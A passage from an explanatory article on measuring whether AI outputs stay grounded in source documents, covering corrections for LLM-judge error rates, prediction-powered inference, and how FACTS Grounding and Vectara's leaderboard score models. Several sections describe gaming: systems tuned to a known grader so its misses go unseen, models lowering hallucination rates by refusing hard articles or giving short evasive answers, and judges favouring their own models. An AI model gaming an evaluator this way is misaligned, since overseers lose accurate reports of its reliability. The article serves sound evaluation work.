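4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

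The interval covers only random variation. It assumes that the grader has the same error rates on labelled and unlabelled claims. The peer-review study acknowledges this assumption about its own data.

### When error rates differ between models

Measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for every model in a comparison saves a lot of labelling, but it can make a worse model rank above a better one.

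Suppose 6.7% of Model A's claims are unsupported, and the grader flags 80% of its unsupported claims and 5% of its supported ones. Model B has 5% unsupported claims, but it paraphrases more freely, so the grader wrongly flags 8% of its supported claims. The grader therefore flags 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 11.6% of B's claims. Correcting with A's rates gives (0.116 − 0.05)/0.75 = 8.8%, so B looks worse than A even though fewer of its claims are unsupported. Grading more claims would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

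Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme reversal in a test on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the estimate worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

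Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (c − f in the notation used here) separately for each model. A J of 1 means the grader is perfect, and a J of 0 means it is no better than chance. The hospital's grader has a J of 0.75. In the biology test, the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the same rates wouldn't work for both. The correction divides any mismatch by J, so the effect of a mismatch grows as the grader gets worse.

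The comparison can still be wrong when the J values are similar. On maths questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The confidence interval for the difference between their J values included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Two models can also have the same J but different catch and false alarm rates. For example, rates of 80% and 5% give the same J as rates of 85% and 10%.

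Fiedler's experiments didn't test groundedness, but the TREC results suggest that groundedness judges have the same problem. People scored gpt41 higher than lg_nt_q4d12l3_c (0.57 against 0.49), while the automatic judge scored it much lower (0.63 against 0.80). If the judge had made errors at the same rates on both, it should also have scored gpt41 higher, apart from chance. A team should therefore measure the error rates separately for each model it compares. Using rates from a public test set is even riskier, because Reader A's rates vary so much between datasets.

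### Prediction-powered inference

If the hospital has to collect new labels for each model anyway, it can ignore the grader and estimate the error rate directly from those labels. Labelling 300 random claims would estimate an error rate near 6.7% to within about 2.8 points, which is better than the 4.1 points from the correction with its 300 labels. The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the grader's rates can be reused, but this is safe only if they stay the same.

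Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = h + λ × (g_all − g_labelled)

Here h is the share of the randomly chosen labelled claims that people call unsupported, g_labelled is the share of those same claims that the grader flags, and g_all is the share it flags in the full set. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the grader's flags affect the result.

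Suppose people check 300 claims and find that 24, or 8%, are unsupported. The grader flags 11% of those 300 claims but 10% of the full set. The sample therefore probably contains slightly more errors than the full set does, so the estimate should be below 8%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8% + (10% − 11%) = 7%. With λ = 0.5, it is 7.5%.

A version called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a grader with the hospital's error rates, the best value is about 0.5, and the margin shrinks from ±2.8 to about ±2.3 points. With the grader, 300 labels give about the same precision as 460 would without it. The gain is modest, but it requires nothing extra if the team is already running the grader.

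The method also handles a bad grader better. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the result from the human labels alone. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, especially when the judge was poor.

PPI++ can still misestimate the gap between two models. In the biology test, it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true gap was 4.8, just outside that interval. PPI++ also needs labels for a random sample of each tested model's output. If staff label mostly suspicious claims, h will be too high unless they weight the sample to match the full set.

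To compare two models, people should label both models' responses to the same requests. Otherwise, a difference in how hard the requests are could be mistaken for a difference between the models. A published comparison should state how many labels each model had, whether any of the grader's error rates were shared between the models, and what the confidence interval covers.

### Systems tuned to a known grader

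Developers often use the same grader to improve a system and to measure the improvement, which makes the test circular. Suppose the hospital deletes all 300 flagged claims from its summaries. Of the remaining 2,700 claims, 40 are unsupported, so the true error rate has fallen from 6.7% to 1.5%. But if the grader labels the remaining claims as it did before, it will flag none of them, and the measured error rate will be zero.

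The correction also fails, giving (0 − 0.05)/0.75 = −6.7% when p = 0. The grader no longer catches 80% of the errors in the new summaries, because the only errors left are ones it can't detect.

The same thing happens more gradually when a team tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best score. Some prompts score well because they reduce errors, and others because they produce errors that the grader misses. As the team keeps selecting, the grader's scores tend to rise faster than human scores would, even if nobody intends it. Training a system on a judge's verdicts, or building a similar judge into the system, can have the same effect.

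In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report that several versions of their system got nearly perfect automatic scores for citation support at one TREC 2025 track. Human scores for their systems at another track ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Because the figures come from different tracks, they illustrate the problem but don't measure how much the automatic scores were inflated.

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation and a variety of methods. To follow this advice, the hospital could use one grader during development and another, from a different model family, for the final test. The second grader may still miss some of the same errors as the first, so staff should also label a new random sample after each major change. They should include claims that the development grader passed, because the remaining errors will be among those.

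## Reading a groundedness benchmark

The same model can rank very differently on different benchmarks. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of 15 models on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark but missed the top 25 on Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. The two tests use different tasks and graders, so both results could be correct.

### The prompts and the all-or-nothing rule

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, each with a document from the web, a request about it and an instruction to answer only from the document. One request is for the outcomes of a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a high score is weak evidence about those kinds of work.

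FACTS Grounding makes 860 of its prompts public and keeps 859 private so that developers can't train on the whole test. A model that scores much higher on the public half may have seen it in training, but a gap alone doesn't prove this. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5 points higher on the public half and Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly 7, although both models were released before the prompts were published.

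Several LLM judges grade each response under the strict rule. The trial summary would fail for saying "July 2025", and even with the date corrected, it would fail for saying "because of side effects". "In France" might pass. The prompt for two of the three original judges allows outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", and judges could disagree about whether Lyon's location qualifies.

### Refusals and copied sentences

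A model tested only on grounding could get a perfect score by refusing every request or by copying the document's first sentence. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the benchmark, it therefore asked for answers that were both grounded and detailed enough to satisfy the user. The judges fail any response that doesn't address the request.

The check made little difference to the first scores:

| Model | Grounding only | After the check |
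|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

The top two models swapped places, and no model lost more than three points. Few responses may have been evasive, but the check is also very lenient, because Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it. In a test on 450 labelled responses, the judges individually caught about 37%, 26% and 19% of the inadequate ones. (The published error rates aren't labelled by class, but only this reading fits the small number of disqualifications.) Since all three judges had to agree, at least four in five inadequate responses in that test would have passed.

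The judges see the request but not the document, because they missed even more of the inadequate responses when they saw both. They can detect that "The company faced challenges" is too vague an answer to a question about falling revenue. But if an answer gives two of the document's five reasons, they can't detect that three are missing. The check removes the worst non-answers, but a model can still gain by writing short, safe answers.

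### How the judges were chosen

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of three judge models and kept the one that did best for each model against human labels on about 400 responses. Even with these prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded responses as grounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. The judges also differed in strictness. On the benchmark's public half, Gemini passed 69% of o1-preview's responses, while GPT-4o passed 50% of them.

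Jacovi and colleagues also found that the judges rated their own responses higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. On a panel of three judges, a bias of that size would raise a model's final score by only about one point.

A reader can check whether favouritism decides a particular comparison by looking at the scores from a judge whose developer made neither model. Gemini 2.0 Flash finished 4.2 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall and 7.6 points ahead in GPT-4o's scores alone, so Google's judge can't have created Gemini's lead. Gemini also finished well ahead of GPT-4o in Claude's scores. This check is possible only when a benchmark publishes each judge's scores separately.

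### Version 2: the same prompts with new judges

Version 2 of FACTS Grounding came out in December 2025 as part of a suite that also tests models on memory, web search and questions about images. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, holds the private prompts and tests the models, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' prompt.

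| Model | Grounding | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 | 52.0% |

The "FACTS Score" in the last column is an average of four tests, only one of which measures groundedness. Gemini 3 Pro leads the suite because it scores well on memory and search. On grounding, it is level with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with similar names can also score very differently, as GPT-5.1 is nearly 20 points below GPT-5.

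Scores under the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of scores that developers reported themselves, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from before version 2. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash score 74.2% and 69.9%. The drop is probably due to the change in judges, because Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts. The preview may have differed a little from the released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models presumably wrote new responses, but neither seems likely to have lowered both scores this much.

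A test that Cheng and colleagues ran on 320 human-labelled responses supports this explanation. It included old and new judges, and their error rates follow from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed | All responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 15% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 29% | 12% | 85% |
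| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 28% | 21% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 49% | 17% | 77% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 68% | 27% | 64% |

Human labellers passed 79% of these responses. The average would have been 86% with the old panel and 70% with the new one. That 16-point difference, on identical text, is close to the drops for the two Gemini models.

The new judges separate grounded responses from ungrounded ones more accurately, with a balanced accuracy of about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5, compared with 53% to 59% for the old judges. But they also fail more responses than human raters do, so on this sample the version 2 score is about as far below the human figure as the version 1 score was above it. Some of the responses that the judges failed and the human raters passed may contain real errors that the raters missed, in which case the new scores are more accurate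 than they appear.

The old judges had done much better in their own test, where they caught between 44% and 68% of ungrounded responses. Newer models may make subtler errors. The earlier results may also be inflated because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts on a test with only about 60 ungrounded responses, and the best score in such a small test is usually partly due to luck.

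### What the judges' errors do to the scores

If the new judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, because the judges wrongly fail 17% and 27% of grounded responses. A model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, so model scores would span a range of about 36 points instead of 100.

This changes how a reader should see the top of the table. Doroshenko reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding test with 76.17%. A score like that appears to leave almost a quarter of responses to improve, but much of the remaining gap may be false alarms, and a better model might gain only a point or two. (GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score is also within the margin of error.)

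The assumption of equal error rates fails at the bottom of the table, where o3's 36.2% is lower than the 42% that a completely ungrounded model should get. The correction formula for a grader's errors would put o3's share of ungrounded responses at about 116%. Disqualified responses may account for part of this, and so may chance, since the test had only 68 ungrounded responses. The judges are also probably better at catching o3's errors than the ones in the test. They can more easily spot a reason to fail a response with six unsupported claims than a response with one, and the strict rule counts both as a single failure. Converting the published scores into true rates therefore requires labelling some of each model's responses.

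The published margins of about ±2 points cover none of this. They almost exactly match the sampling error expected from 1,719 pass/fail results, so they show only how much a score might move with different prompts of the same kind. Changing the judges moved the scores by about seven times as much.

Version 2 also has no judge from Anthropic or xAI. If each judge favoured its own company's models by three points, Google's and OpenAI's models would gain about 1.5 points over the others. That is too little to explain GPT-5's 7.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5, but it could change the order of models with closer scores. This bias is harder for readers to check for in version 2, because there is no neutral judge for comparing Google's models with OpenAI's.

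### Vectara's leaderboard and its answer rate

Vectara asks each model to summarise a set of articles, using only the information in each one. The company's trained checker, HHEM, scores every summary, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The headline figure is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, so lower is better.

The prompt also gives the model a sentence to use if it can't summarise an article. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate beside it. Some refusals are correct, for example when the text is unreadable. But Vectara acknowledges that a model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles.

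Suppose two models would make exactly the same errors on 1,000 articles, hallucinating on 100 of them. Model A answers everything, so its rate is 10%. Model B refuses the 200 hardest articles, which would have produced 50 of its errors. Its rate is 50/800, or 6.25%. To undo this, a reader can calculate the share of all articles that get a summary without a hallucination:

share = answer rate × (1 − hallucination rate)

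This is 1 × 0.90 = 90% for Model A and 0.80 × 0.9375 = 75% for Model B. FACTS Grounding effectively publishes this kind of figure, since a refusal should count as a failure on that benchmark.

Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the articles, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If Model B refused only the 50 hardest articles and would have made 25 errors on them, its error rate would be 75/950 = 7.9%, still about two points lower than Model A's.

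An earlier version of the leaderboard dropped some of the documents that any model had refused to summarise. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) quotes the leaderboard's note on this. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both had hallucination rates of about 3% on the remaining documents, but on the full set GPT-4 Turbo's rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher. Both models had summarised every document, so other models' refusals had changed the comparison between them. With 1,000 documents, each rate had a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the data were compatible with both the tie and the small gap.

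No part of the process checks whether a summary is complete. The instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length but set no minimum, so a model that copied one sentence from each article would have an answer rate of 100% and probably a hallucination rate close to zero. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, and a very low hallucination rate is suspicious if the average length is also very low.

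### Longer and harder articles

The original test used 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. By 2025 the leading models' scores were clustered near the top. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as a reference manual explaining how a chip's pins determine its start-up mode.

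Rates rose, and the differences between models grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

The leader's rate in early 2024 had also been about 3%, but the newer model was summarising much harder material. The similar rates therefore don't show that nothing had improved in two years.

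It is uncertain how much of the rise comes from the new articles. Vectara attributes it to their length and difficulty, and longer, more complex articles in the new set did produce higher rates. But the prompt also changed, and the grader may have changed too. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* was still using HHEM-2.1, while the new one uses Vectara's commercial model. In Vectara's own tests on news summaries, the commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least twice as many hallucinated responses as the open version of HHEM-2.1, so a switch between those two could double the measured rate without any change in the summaries. HHEM may also raise more false alarms on long and technical texts, which would make them look harder to summarise than they are.

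Running the new grader on the old summaries would separate these effects, as the test on 320 responses did for FACTS Grounding. Until that is done, the old and new rates are results from different tests. The larger set does reduce random error. For a rate of 13.6%, the margin of error is about ±0.8 points, so chance can't explain the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the leader.

### Why the two rankings differ

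GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are close to the top of FACTS Grounding and well down Vectara's list. Several differences between the tests could contribute:

| | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara's new leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer varied requests about a document | Summarise an article |
| Typical response | Long | At most 20% of the article |
| Difficult material | Excludes requests needing expertise or complex reasoning | Includes technical manuals |
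| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | HHEM |
| Refusals | Should fail the first check | Left out of the rate |
| Evasive or incomplete answers | Some fail the first check | No penalty |

The last row probably helps small models. HHEM will flag little in a response that sticks closely to the article's wording and leaves out anything complicated. On FACTS Grounding, such a response would sometimes fail the first check, but that check is too lenient for this to explain a large difference.

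The graders seem at least as important. HHEM is a trained checker, and checkers of that kind can struggle with a sentence that combines facts from distant parts of a document. A capable model is more likely to write such sentences. An LLM judge should connect the facts more easily, particularly when GPT-5 grades a GPT-5 response. Vectara's ranking may therefore penalise some correct synthesis, and Google's may overrate models that resemble its judges. Human labels on a few hundred responses from both tests would show which effect is larger.

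### Do reasoning models do worse?

Models that reason at length before they answer seem to do poorly in Vectara's results. All the well-known ones it lists have hallucination rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks outside the top 25 despite its strong reasoning. In the first FACTS results, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview also took the last two places, about nine points behind the small GPT-4o mini. Evasive answers don't explain the gap, because the first check, which disqualifies them, lowered the two models' scores by half a point or less.

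In version 2, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini come last, at 36.2% and 29.3%, behind GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first and scores 45.6%. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also reason before answering, and they are among the top four. This suggests that reasoning itself doesn't make models depart from a document, and that the o-series models' low scores more likely come from how OpenAI trained them.

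A reasoning model may also add more information from outside the context. In VeriGray's human-labelled summaries, few of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but it tied for the highest share of sentences that were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge. Vectara tells models not to infer anything or use outside knowledge, so a strict grader could count many true and helpful additions as failures.

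Length is another possible cause. If reasoning models write longer responses, more of their responses will fail the strict rule even if each claim is just as reliable. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models they compare also differ in size, age and training. A fair test would run one model on the same documents with reasoning on and off, and compare unsupported claims per response as well as pass rates.

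### Questions for a headline figure

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot whose answers are "97% grounded". The number could describe a very reliable product or a poor one, depending on the answers to these questions:

1. **What counted as support?** If claims passed whenever the document didn't contradict them, an answer full of inventions could score 100%. The company should also state how it treated outside knowledge.
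2. **What is it 97% of?** If it is 97% of claims and a typical answer has 30 claims, only about 40% of answers are free of errors, assuming that the errors are independent. If it is 97% of whole answers, the product is far better.
3. **What scale and pass mark did the grader use?** On some five-point scales, an answer with invented additions gets a 3, which may be a pass.
4. **Which grader was it, and which version?** Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.8% to 74.2% on the same prompts when the judges changed. A comparison with a competitor is worth little unless the same grader and prompt produced both figures.
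5. **How often is the grader wrong on answers like these?** If it catches only half of the ungrounded answers and raises no false alarms, the 3% that failed are really 6%. The company should have measured this on its own chatbot's answers.
6. **What happened to refusals and very short answers?** If the chatbot refused a fifth of the requests and the company left them out, only 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 78% of requests got a grounded answer.
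7. **How wide is the confidence interval, and what does it cover?** With 200 answers, the margin is about ±2.4 points, so a rival's 95% may be no worse. Most published intervals, like those for FACTS Grounding, cover only the choice of test items and leave out the grader's mistakes.
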